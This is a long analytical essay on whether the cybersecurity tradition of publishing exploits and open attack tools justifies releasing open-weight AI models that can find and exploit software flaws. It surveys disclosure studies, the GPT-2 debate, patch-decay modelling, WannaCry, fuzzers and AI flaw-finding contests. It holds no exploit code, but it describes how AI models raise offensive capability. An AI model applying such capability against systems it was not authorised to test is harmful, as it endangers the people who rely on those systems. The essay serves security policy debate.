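# Single-purpose attack tools and general-purpose AI: does the cybersecurity case for open release carry over?

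## The argument from open attack tools and the objection to it

Computer security researchers look for mistakes in other people's software. For decades they have published what they found, often with working attack code, and many of them credit this openness with making software safer. Since 2019 people in AI have cited the practice as a reason to release capable AI models openly. Their argument, the cyber precedent, is that open models will serve security because open attack tools did. Critics answer that correcting a mistake stops the published attack on it but doesn't stop an AI model from finding other mistakes.

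### Flaws, exploits and models

A program that opens PDF documents might contain a mistake that lets a specially built document take control of the computer when someone opens it. The mistake is a flaw, or vulnerability: an error in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The document is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses a particular flaw to gain access or control. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the company that makes the program does not know about it. When the company finds out, it writes a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, and sends it out as an update. On computers that have not installed the update, the flaw is now an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known or already fixed elsewhere but still present. *About Project Zero* (Tsai, 2019) points out that some users have no update to install, because companies do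 not always update old versions of their software.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training produces). A closed model is available only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch how people use it and cut them off. Either kind becomes an agent when someone sets it up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to what it finds. An agent asked to check the PDF program can read the code, test for a suspected flaw, look at the result and try again without a person typing each instruction.

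### Why researchers publish

Software makers fix flaws faster when the public knows about them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave an economic explanation in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He argued that a flaw hurts users far more than it hurts the company, so the company treats it as a public-relations problem, and publicity makes that problem acute. He wrote that companies ignored private reports, dismissed announcements without details as "theoretical", and started fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. The usual practice today, called responsible or coordinated disclosure, gives the maker a head start. Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero (2019), gives makers 90 days. Its researchers had earlier let makers choose the date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months. Of the 2,131 flaws subject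 to the team's deadline by July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% in time. Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to come out at any given moment.

Publication also helps the people who defend a system. They can run the attack code against their own machines, check that a patch works and decide which patches to install first. Attackers may already know about the flaw. Project Zero reports that they regularly find the same flaws as researchers, and that they analyse patches to learn what was repaired, whether or not anyone publishes the details. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 argues in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* that well-funded attackers write their own exploits, so secrecy deprives only defenders. He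 concedes that publication can also do harm. In December 2025 attackers picked up public attack code for React2Shell, a flaw in a set of web software components, and targeted more than 50 organisations within hours. Some published code is much less useful to attackers. Project Zero usually demonstrates only one step of a longer attack, and an attacker needs considerable further work to make it usable. This defence does not apply to complete, working tools.

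Evidence on the other side comes from Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, which traced 473 flaws that attackers were exploiting in 2019. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, they found that publishing attack code before a patch did not make companies fix the problem faster. In those fairly rare cases, the researchers wrote in SC Magazine, attackers got a 47-day head start. The sample contains only flaws that attackers did use, so it probably overstates the danger of a typical publication. The study also measures something different from the work of Arora and colleagues, who looked at how fast makers produce a patch once a flaw is public. Together, the two studies support telling the maker first and publishing afterwards, but they offer little support for publishing attack code before a patch exists.

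### The dispute over GPT-2

This reasoning entered AI in February 2019, when the US company OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained to predict the next word in a text, and could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI feared mass-produced fake news, spam and impersonation, so it withheld the full model and released a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement, presents this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and mentions cybersecurity among the fields that have long debated such decisions. In May the company settled on what it called staged release, which meant publishing successively larger models with time in between to see what people did with each. It released the 124-million-parameter model in February, the 355-million model in May, the 774-million model in August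 and the full 1.5-billion model in November.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thought the comparison with security was wrong. In security, EFF explained, a researcher withholds a flaw until somebody has fixed it and then publishes. With GPT-2, OpenAI had no vendor to warn, because the weakness was society's readiness to believe what it reads, and a delay would not fix that. EFF concluded that OpenAI should at least give academics the full model. But the same observation can also support withholding the model, since publication helps defenders less when nobody can patch the weakness.

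Jeremy Howard of the AI teaching group fast.ai tried to weigh both sides fairly in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He estimated that copying the model would take another organisation at least a couple of months and about $100,000. He valued the delay because he wanted AI to have the kind of warning that security researchers expect before the details of a flaw are published. The cost troubled him because it shut out small organisations, while the attackers he worried about most, foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, could easily pay it. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same models to spot and answer the disinformation. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

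Other researchers published their models. Rowan Zellers and his team at the University of Washington built Grover, which generated fake news articles and could also tell its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97% accuracy. In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), Zellers borrowed threat modelling from security, where defenders study the attacks an adversary might use, and argued that defenders therefore need the strongest generator available. Training the largest Grover cost only $35,000, and a serious adversary could easily spend more. The team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt GPT-2 with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reasoned that many others could do the same and that such models were the best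 means of countering generated text, so they released theirs. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding a model slows research into countermeasures more than it slows copying.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the full model in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know of every threat. Advocates of openness still cite the episode, including Nathan Lambert, whose *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, in Interconnects, treats the alarm of 2026 as a repeat of it. The episode is weak evidence about stronger models, because GPT-2 repeated itself and wandered off the subject, and Zellers had defended release partly by arguing that the generators of 2019 could not yet do much damage.

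### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then both at the University of Oxford, noticed that much of this debate relied on ideas from computer security, and asked whether those ideas applied to AI. International relations scholars use "offense-defense balance" to mean the relative ease of attacking and defending. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applies the term to whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. The framework considers only deliberate misuse. It also excludes the other benefits of open science, so a finding that publication favors attackers is not by itself a reason for secrecy. The balance depends on four factors.

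One factor is who would have the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Publication gives attackers little if they could have found the same thing alone or got it from other attackers, and it gives defenders little if they already knew. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders have missed this one, and it is redundant when there is a single, obvious way to misuse a technology. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular form of the argument, that another group will soon publish the same result, because a whole field could use it as an excuse. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they want everyone in the field to make.

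The effect of a publication also depends on who can use it. Would-be attackers have to come across the work and understand it. It may contain everything an attack requires, or only a part that needs large further investment. Knowledge meant for defence may also help attackers. For example, the design of a detection system can show how to avoid detection. Those who gain most from a publication are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. The range of people in this zone depends on what is published. Ready-made exploit code extends it down to people with hardly any expertise, whom security researchers call script kiddies. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it upwards. Trained model weights matter most to people who could not have paid for the training.

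Whether a fix exists matters just as much. This depends on how many people will look for one after publication, whether the weakness is superficial or part of how the system works, and whether defenders can detect the attack and detection is enough to stop or deter it. Some attacks are so powerful that they overwhelm any defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of nuclear engineering in the 1960s, when the blueprint of a centrifuge would have helped a country build a bomb but would not have helped anyone build a bunker.

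The last factor is how hard it is to spread the fix. The owner of a website changes its code once and every visitor benefits, but locks have to be fixed building by building. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems that offices and hotels use. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys.

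Nearly all of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. There is a constant supply of flaws, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers are likely to find them on their own. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore found a reasonable case for disclosing flaws, at least after the maker has had time to prepare.

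They did not think the same was true of AI research. AI takes over activities that used to need a human, so its misuse tends to exploit people's habits and trust. In one case they cite, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that like a software flaw or would want to. Detection helps less than it seems, because attackers can train their systems to evade the detector and screening everyone's calls would be expensive and intrusive. Without publication, defenders such as Facebook, with its many AI researchers, are often the most likely to discover an AI technique, while many attackers lack both the talent and the computing power. The tentative conclusion was that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

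Seven years after GPT-2, the most disputed models are ones that attack software. The framework's case against AI publication rested mainly on social weaknesses that nobody can patch, but it rated software as the easiest thing to patch. A Just Security article on Anthropic's Mythos model makes the related point that AI can be used to patch flaws at scale almost as readily as to exploit them. The framework's 2020 conclusion about AI therefore does not automatically apply to these models. Its favourable conclusion about publishing software flaws does not automatically apply either, because a model can keep producing knowledge of new flaws, while a публication covers only one. The framework's four questions are still the right ones, but they need new answers for these models.

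Three models come up constantly in the current argument:

- April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from the US company Anthropic. Anthropic restricted access and declined a general release. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, suspects that the cost of running it had something to do with this.
- June 2026: GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.
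- August 2026: GLM-5.3, also open-weight and from Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights, because of the model's hacking ability.

### The cyber precedent, step by step

Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, states the precedent most plainly. People raised the same fear about Metasploit (a collection of ready-made exploits), about fuzzing and about Kali Linux (an operating system that comes with attack tools installed). Each time, he writes, the argument that such tools benefit defenders won "because it was the correct one". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add a reason: defenders had the same free tools as attackers and better access to the systems under test. Hugging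 Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* carries the thought over to AI, where open models would give defenders the class of capability that attackers can reach for. None of them sets the argument out in full. With its assumptions spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers can get much of the capability without the release, by finding flaws or building tools themselves.
2. Defenders can use a released tool at least as well as attackers can.
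3. A released tool stops being dangerous once software makers fix the flaws it uses.
4. Each fix leaves attackers with fewer ways in.
5. Fixes reach most machines before most attackers can act.
6. Turning a tool against a particular target takes skill, so a release adds few capable attackers.
7. If a release does more harm than expected, people can still contain it afterwards.
8. Open release of attack tools served security because premises 1 to 7 held, at least roughly, and they hold for capable AI models as well.

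Therefore, open release of capable AI models will serve security.

Some defenders of openness would not accept all eight premises. Kapoor and Narayanan, for instance, expect under-defended systems such as schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, which qualifies premise 2. The objection is to premises 3 to 7, and if it is right, premise 8 cannot extend the argument to AI. It consists of five claimed differences between a released exploit and a released general model.

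- Expiry. The exploit for the PDF program is useless on every computer that has installed the patch. A model does not depend on that flaw or on any other single flaw, so no patch disables it. This attacks premise 3, that fixes make a released tool harmless.
- Renewal. Programmers keep writing new code with new mistakes in it, and the model can look for those too. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix raises this about Mythos, which he wants locked away behind serious checks on its users. The target is premise 4: if new flaws replace the old ones, a fix does not leave attackers with fewer ways in.
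- Speed. In a case that The Decoder describes, AI turned a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes, where experienced engineers used to need days. If that is typical, premise 5 fails, because attackers can act before the fix reaches most machines.
- Adaptation. An exploit does one thing, and a person has to fit it to the target. An agent can examine the system in front of it and change its plan when something fails. Premise 6 counted on the scarcity of people with the skill to do this.
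- Recall. The developer of a closed model can spot misuse, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. With open weights, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns, those options are gone for good. Saxe, who opposes restricting Mythos, is just as worried about this as the critics of openness: Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects attackers to run long hacking tasks "from the shadows". That contradicts premise 7, the hope of containing a harmful release afterwards.

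A published exploit, like a released model, cannot be recalled, because copies spread within hours. Patching the vulnerability contains the damage from an exploit, so the inability to recall a model matters mainly because models, unlike exploits, do not expire.

Premises 1 and 2 still hold after all five points, and much of the reply to the objection starts from them. A model that keeps finding new flaws can find them for the software's maker first, and machine speed is as useful for writing patches as for writing exploits. Expiry also clearly distinguishes a model from an exploit, but not from every older tool. A fuzzer, which feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs to find ones that make it fail, never depended on a single flaw, and security researchers still released fuzzers freely.

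## What earlier open tools were, and which of them expired

Fuzzers are among the older tools that no patch could disable. At least four kinds of attack tool have reached the public, mostly because their makers published them and sometimes because a copy leaked. Critics of open models usually compare the models with single exploits, the only one of these kinds that depends on one particular flaw.

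| Kind of tool | Examples | What it depends on | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exploit | EternalBlue | One flaw | The patch, on each machine that installs it |
| Tool that abuses normal system behaviour | Mimikatz | A design choice in the operating system, and control of a machine | A redesign, or security software that recognises the tool |
| Attack framework | Metasploit, Cobalt Strike | People who keep adding exploits and other components | Patches disable single components; detection hampers the rest |
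| General flaw finder | AFL, symbolic execution, the AI Cyber Challenge systems | Programs that still contain flaws it is able to find | Nothing in general, though it runs dry on a given program |

### How an exploit runs out of targets

Suppose that N machines have a flaw on the day its patch comes out. An exploit for that flaw works only where the patch is missing, so after t days

machines still exposed = N × u(t)

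where u(t) is the unpatched share, the fraction of the N machines that have not yet installed the patch. It starts at 1 and falls as people update. The simplest assumption is a constant half-life of h days, which means that half of the machines still unpatched today will have the patch h days from now. Then u(t) = 2^(−t/h). With one million machines and a half-life of 30 days, the unpatched share after 59 days is 2^(−59/30), or 0.256, and the exploit still works on about 256,000 machines.

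The 30-day half-life is illustrative, but the security company Qualys (2003) derived the same figure for critical flaws from 1.5 million scans of real systems. It also found that the half-life doubled with each step down in severity. Later estimates vary a lot. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) settles on about 100 days, which would leave 664,000 of the million machines exposed on day 59. The Cyentia Institute's *Patching, Fast and Slow* puts the half-life at 36 days for Microsoft systems, which would leave 321,000 machines exposed, and at 369 days for network appliances and devices, which would leave 895,000. How fast an exploit expires therefore depends heavily on what it attacks.

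A constant half-life also gets the shape of the curve wrong. With h = 30, 85% of machines are still unpatched after a week and about 0.02% after a year. Qualys found that 63% of critical flaws were still open after a week in 2025, and the Cyentia Institute found that 16% of flaws were still open after a year. These studies count flaws across many organisations, not machines with one particular flaw, so the comparison is rough. But it makes sense that patching would be fast at first and then slow down, because some machines update themselves within days and others have no one looking after them.

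A flaw does no harm until somebody has an exploit for it, so Lohn and Jackson multiply the share of systems still unpatched by the chance that an exploit exists, using historical data on flaws that became public before a patch did. The result peaks at 41% of systems on day 55 and falls to 8.5% after a year. By their formula, the chance that an exploit exists on day 55 is about 52%, which implies that about 78% of systems are still unpatched. If a researcher had published a working exploit by then, that chance would be 100%, and the full 78% of systems would be exploitable. Publishing an exploit does the most harm early, while the unpatched share is high, which is a further reason to wait until after the patch.

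### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue attacked a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. Microsoft described it as one of the exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit that April. EternalBlue can be used to test whether exploits expire, but because it was leaked, it provides little evidence about the benefits of deliberate publication.

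On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, somebody launched WannaCry, which used EternalBlue to spread by itself from one computer to the next. WannaCry was ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands money. According to Microsoft (2017), the exploit code was built to work only against unpatched copies of Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 or older versions. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. That figure is close to the worked example's 256,000 only by coincidence, because far more than a million machines ran the affected versions of Windows, and an unpatched machine was still safe if a firewall kept the worm out.

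WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS), the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and most of the others shut down their own systems as a precaution. The National Audit Office reports an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, and five emergency departments had to send patients elsewhere. Every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch. The health service's IT body had told them to do so in March and April but could not force them to. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none passed.

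A researcher stopped WannaCry the same evening by making a certain internet address reachable. The program was written to shut down if it could reach that address. The EternalBlue exploit still worked, and in late June another destructive worm, NotPetya, used it to spread. Two years later, Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* (2019) reported more detections of WannaCry than of all other ransomware families combined, although a detection only means that security software noticed an attempt. Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, counted 5,565 machines on the open internet that still appeared vulnerable. Some were probably decoys set up by researchers, but he expected thousands to be real, whereas none would have remained if the number of vulnerable machines had halved every 30 days.

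So an exploit is inert only on patched machines until the number of remaining targets, N × u(t), reaches zero, which can take decades for popular software. The critics of open models are still right that this number can only fall, as long as new machines come with the fix. The exception is a patch that repairs only part of the flaw, because a slightly altered exploit may still work.

### Mimikatz, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

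Mimikatz, which the French programmer Benjamin Delpy released in 2011, extracts users' passwords, or data that serves the same purpose, from the memory of Windows computers. Windows keeps them there so that people do not have to type their passwords again for every server they connect to. Someone who already has administrator rights on a computer can use Mimikatz to read them and then log in to other computers as those users. There is no single mistake to patch, because Mimikatz relies on Windows working as designed rather than on a flaw in the usual sense.

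Microsoft redesigned the system instead. From 2013, new versions of Windows stopped keeping readable passwords in memory by default, and Windows 10 added an optional feature that stores such data in an isolated area. The decay formula also fits these changes if u(t) is the share of machines without the new protections, but the half-life is then closer to the time organisations take to replace their systems. Mimikatz lost some of its power through these changes but remains in use. It also made patches less effective against other tools. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with code that stole passwords much as Mimikatz does, so it could enter a network through one unpatched computer, collect an administrator's password there and move on to computers that had the patch.

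Metasploit, which HD Moore started in 2003, is a framework that people add exploits to. It separates the exploit, which gets into a machine, from the payload, which runs once the exploit has worked. Contributors can therefore combine a new exploit with existing payloads, and users can run the result without understanding the flaw it exploits. Contributors added EternalBlue in May 2017, the month of the WannaCry attack.

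Each exploit in Metasploit works on fewer machines over time, but the collection stays useful because people keep adding new ones. Suppose contributors add one exploit every 30 days, on the day its patch comes out. Each exploit targets a different flaw on the same million machines, and the number of machines it works on halves every 30 days. Right after an addition, the newest exploit works on all one million machines, the previous one on 500,000, the one before that on 250,000, and so on. As exploits accumulate, the total approaches two million, counting a machine once for each exploit that works on it. The total falls to about one million before the next addition brings it back up, so the average machine stays open to between one and two of the exploits. Real collections are messier, since many exploits attack products that few people use. If the contributors stopped, the total would halve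 every 30 days. The case against open models rests on the claim that the model itself can do the contributors' work of producing new exploits.

Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, depends on exploits even less. It is a commercial product that security testers use to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network, keep control of the machines they have entered and coordinate their work. The seller screens its customers, but criminals use pirated copies. Patches make a network harder to enter but hardly affect Cobalt Strike once an intruder is inside. Defenders rely on recognising the program or its network traffic, so attackers change both.

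Fixes never made Mimikatz, Metasploit or Cobalt Strike harmless, so if openness about such tools improved security on balance, it did so for other reasons.

### Fuzzers as a precedent for AI

Fuzzers come closest to what people fear from a general model, because they find flaws that nobody knew about. The best-known free one, AFL, came out in 2013. The user gives it a program and a few ordinary input files. AFL changes some bytes in a file, runs the program on it and records which parts of the code ran. If the altered file reaches code that no earlier file had reached, AFL keeps it as a starting point for more changes. It saves files that crash the program in a separate folder for the user. AFL repeats this hundreds or thousands of times a second, so it can get deep into the program even though it makes its changes blindly.

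Symbolic execution is a more mathematical method. It treats the input as an unknown, follows the program's instructions, collects the conditions that the input must meet at each fork, and uses an equation solver to find an input that meets them all. If a program continues only when seven times some number equals 91, a fuzzer has to find 13 by chance, while the solver calculates it. The method's weakness is that the number of paths doubles with each independent two-way fork, so a stretch of code with 20 such forks has more than a million paths.

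A fuzzer eventually runs out of new flaws to find in a particular program. Lohn and Jackson model the number of new flaws found in week t as C × t^(−α), where C is the starting rate and α expresses how much harder each flaw is to find than the last. Simple fuzzers had an α between 2 and 4. The people who report flaws to companies for rewards had an α of about 0.4 as a group. Lohn and Jackson estimate C at 85.5 for a fuzzer and 6 for the people. With α = 3, the fuzzer finds fewer flaws than the people from the third week on. By week ten it finds about one every three months, while the people still find more than two a week. In the model, the total number of flaws found has a limit only if α is above 1. For this fuzzer, the limit is about 43 flaws after the first week. A real program has a finite number of flaws, so the total is limited in practice even when α is below 1.

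In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan base their best historical argument on these tools. They point out that fuzzers and symbolic execution engines have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years, because they work at a scale no person can match. Anyone could download them, defenders adopted them, and the defence side of the industry paid for most of their development. Kapoor and Narayanan write that language models are a real improvement, but on tools that were already far better than unaided researchers. Society absorbed the larger step, from unaided researchers to these tools, without extraordinary government intervention, so they doubt that the step to language models calls for it.

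Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions did harm. For a time, they write, self-spreading malware completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and teenagers could bring down major websites. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, cites an estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. He ran the response at an investment bank that cut itself off from the internet for a week in January 2003 to patch its machines against one of these worms. The damage fell after Microsoft, under pressure from customers and politicians, took 8,500 employees off new Windows features for two months and retrained them to write secure software. But fuzzers did not cause those worms, which spread through flaws common to most computers of the time. The episode shows that waiting for defenders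 to catch up can be expensive, but it isn't evidence that free tools for finding flaws did harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan's example holds up well on that narrower point.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has twice held contests for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, the systems also had to exploit the flaws they found, but they worked on simplified programs in an artificial environment. The winner, Mayhem, relied on fuzzing and symbolic execution. The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025 added large language models and used real open-source software. Contestants had to find and repair flaws but no longer had to write exploits.

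Seven teams reached the final, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, many modelled on past ones. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 unplanted flaws and supplied patches for 11. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later reviewed the competition records and counted 25 unplanted flaws in ten software projects, 12 of them patched.

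DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that this figure is per successful submission, which could be an input that triggered a flaw, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a bundle of related findings, so it is not the cost of finding a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. That overstates the cost per flaw, because several teams found the same flaws and the money also paid for patches and for finding unplanted flaws. It is still far less than the larger rewards that companies pay for a single report, which run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

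Language models accounted for only part of the success. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs, without any language model, and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven competing systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, 22 different ones in all. The language models helped most where random changes to the input rarely work, for instance where the input had to be a valid spreadsheet or survive decompression before it reached the flawed code. They were also good at finding what a recent change to a program had broken, and 15 of the 22 flaws came from tasks of that type. In Lohn and Jackson's terms, the models seem to have lowered α. They extended the search to flaws that a fuzzer would not have reached by running longer.

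Patching was less reliable. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the crash reports for the planted flaws and asked for patches. Experts rejected 38% of the patches that had passed every automatic test. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash but left the underlying mistake in place, and others changed what the program did. Two of the most accurate competitors still got 16% and 21% wrong. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but wrong patches affect whether an exploit expires, because it stops working only if the patch removes the flaw.

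*ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, notes that DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and DARPA has since confirmed that all seven did. A defence agency thus paid for advanced flaw finders and gave them to everyone, on the theory that defenders would gain more. The release put the cyber precedent into practice during the AI debate, but it is limited evidence about open-weight models because the language models inside the systems were almost all closed. About 94% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest to Google and xAI. Someone who misuses such a system can lose access to the model that does the difficult reasoning, unless they replace it with an open-weight one. The release is also too recent to show who benefits. Zhang and colleagues doubt that small software projects can easily adopt the systems, which ran on cloud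 clusters at hundreds of dollars per challenge.

### What a fuzzer leaves to people

The usual answer to Kapoor and Narayanan is that a fuzzer does only the first part of an attacker's work. It produces inputs that make a program fail, and somebody has to judge which failures matter. Most do not. In one set of experiments that Lohn and Jackson cite, about 4,000 crashes came from 363 distinct bugs, and many bugs are no use to an attacker. The attacker then has to turn a crash into an exploit that takes control of the program despite the protections in modern operating systems. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, stress that an input which crashes a program is not yet an exploit. Once the exploit works, the attacker still has to find targets, get the exploit to them and avoid detection. The same limit applies to the AI Cyber Challenge, where a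 team proved a flaw by submitting an input that triggered it, such as one that caused a crash.

Even finding flaws took more skill and money than "freely available" suggests. Before a fuzzer can test most software, a programmer has to write a harness, a small program that feeds the altered inputs to the right part of the code. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge left five projects unscored because the projects had no harnesses. Healey recalls that Mayhem found nearly 14,000 flaws, 250 of them new, in Debian, a popular version of the Linux operating system. He adds that this took a dedicated team and a specialised supercomputer. He thinks models such as Mythos have now made that power available to everyone. That overstates access to Mythos, which its developer restricts, and would better fit a comparable open-weight model.

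The division of labour also helps explain why fuzzers became defensive tools. When a fuzzer crashes a program, the maintainer has nearly everything needed to start a repair: the input that caused the crash, the source code, and knowledge of how the program should work. An attacker with the same crash still has to write the exploit and carry out the attack. Free fuzzers therefore saved defenders a larger share of their work than they saved attackers. This advantage was limited, because a repair protects users only once it reaches them, and Healey argues that patching flaws will always be harder than finding them. A model that can also do the skilled work that slowed attackers after a crash removes the advantage, and Claude Mythos Preview has already built working exploits from published patches.

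Defenders of openness can fairly reply that people had automated much of this before. The systems in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge wrote exploits, though only for simplified programs. Metasploit let people run exploits they could not have written. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, gives the example of IDA Pro, a tool for working out what a program does without its source code. This was slow manual work until IDA Pro opened it to many more people. On this view, AI is the next in a long series of tools that made rare skills common.

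The essay itself expresses much more concern about where this leads. It describes attack frameworks that already contain a language model, such as Villager, a recent program from a Chinese company that uses a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek to automate whole sequences of attack steps. Villager's model makes choices that a person makes when using Metasploit, such as which exploit to use and what to do when it fails. Earlier tools each automated one part of an attack and needed a skilled person to connect it to the rest, which limited how many people could use them well.

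Much of the claimed contrast therefore disappears once the comparison includes more than exploits. A model does not expire, which clearly distinguishes it from EternalBlue and less sharply from Mimikatz, which wore out gradually, but Metasploit and AFL do not expire either. Since many open tools never wore out, critics cannot argue that openness used to work only because they did. A model also differs from a fuzzer only by degree in finding flaws, though it reaches some that a fuzzer misses, as the 22 in the AI Cyber Challenge show. That difference could still matter a great deal, because an α below 1 would mean that the search keeps producing flaws instead of leveling off.

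The contrast is strongest in the work that comes after a flaw is found. Someone without training who runs AFL gets a folder of crashes and cannot do much with it. With every earlier tool, the number of capable attackers depended on how many people had the skill. That would no longer be true if an untrained person could give a model a target and get a working intrusion. This would be a difference in kind, even if each step had a precedent. If an expert still has to choose the target, correct the model's mistakes and keep the attack going, the model amounts to a better fuzzer combined with a better Metasploit, and Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent applies to it fairly well.

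## Evidence that general models keep finding new flaws

Critics of open models need to show renewal, which means that a single released tool or model yields working attacks on flaws nobody knew of when it came out. Showing that a model outlasts patches is not enough. Metasploit and AFL could not provide renewal without skilled people. Building an exploit from a published patch, as in a recent experiment with Firefox, does not count as renewal because the patch has already revealed the flaw.

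### Four separate abilities

Headlines about AI finding vulnerabilities can refer to any of four abilities. In the PDF program, again, a model recognises a known flaw when it spots a mistake that somebody has already described, for instance in an older version. It finds an unknown flaw when it reads the code and correctly reports a mistake that nobody has described. It proves the flaw by producing a document that makes the program fail because of that mistake. It builds an exploit when the document makes the program run the attacker's commands, despite the protections of a modern operating system. For renewal, a model has to find an unknown flaw, prove it and exploit it.

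GLM-5.3's best-known score measures how well it can prove a known flaw, an ability that is easy to confuse with discovering new ones. When Z.ai announced the model, Axios reported that it had scored 84.5% on a test called CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In CyberGym, a model is given a program's code and a written description of a flaw in it, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. All 1,507 flaws were already public. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis of the launch, also distinguishes proof from discovery. It cites a result from CyberGym's makers, whose agents produced 759 crashes. After people sorted through them, nine turned out to be zero-days.

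### Flaws found in real software

The largest body of evidence comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Version 150 of Mozilla's Firefox browser contained fixes for 271 flaws that the model had found.

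Independent firms confirmed nearly 1,600 of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed, or 90.6%, according to *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). Experts and fuzzers had already examined some of the code for years.

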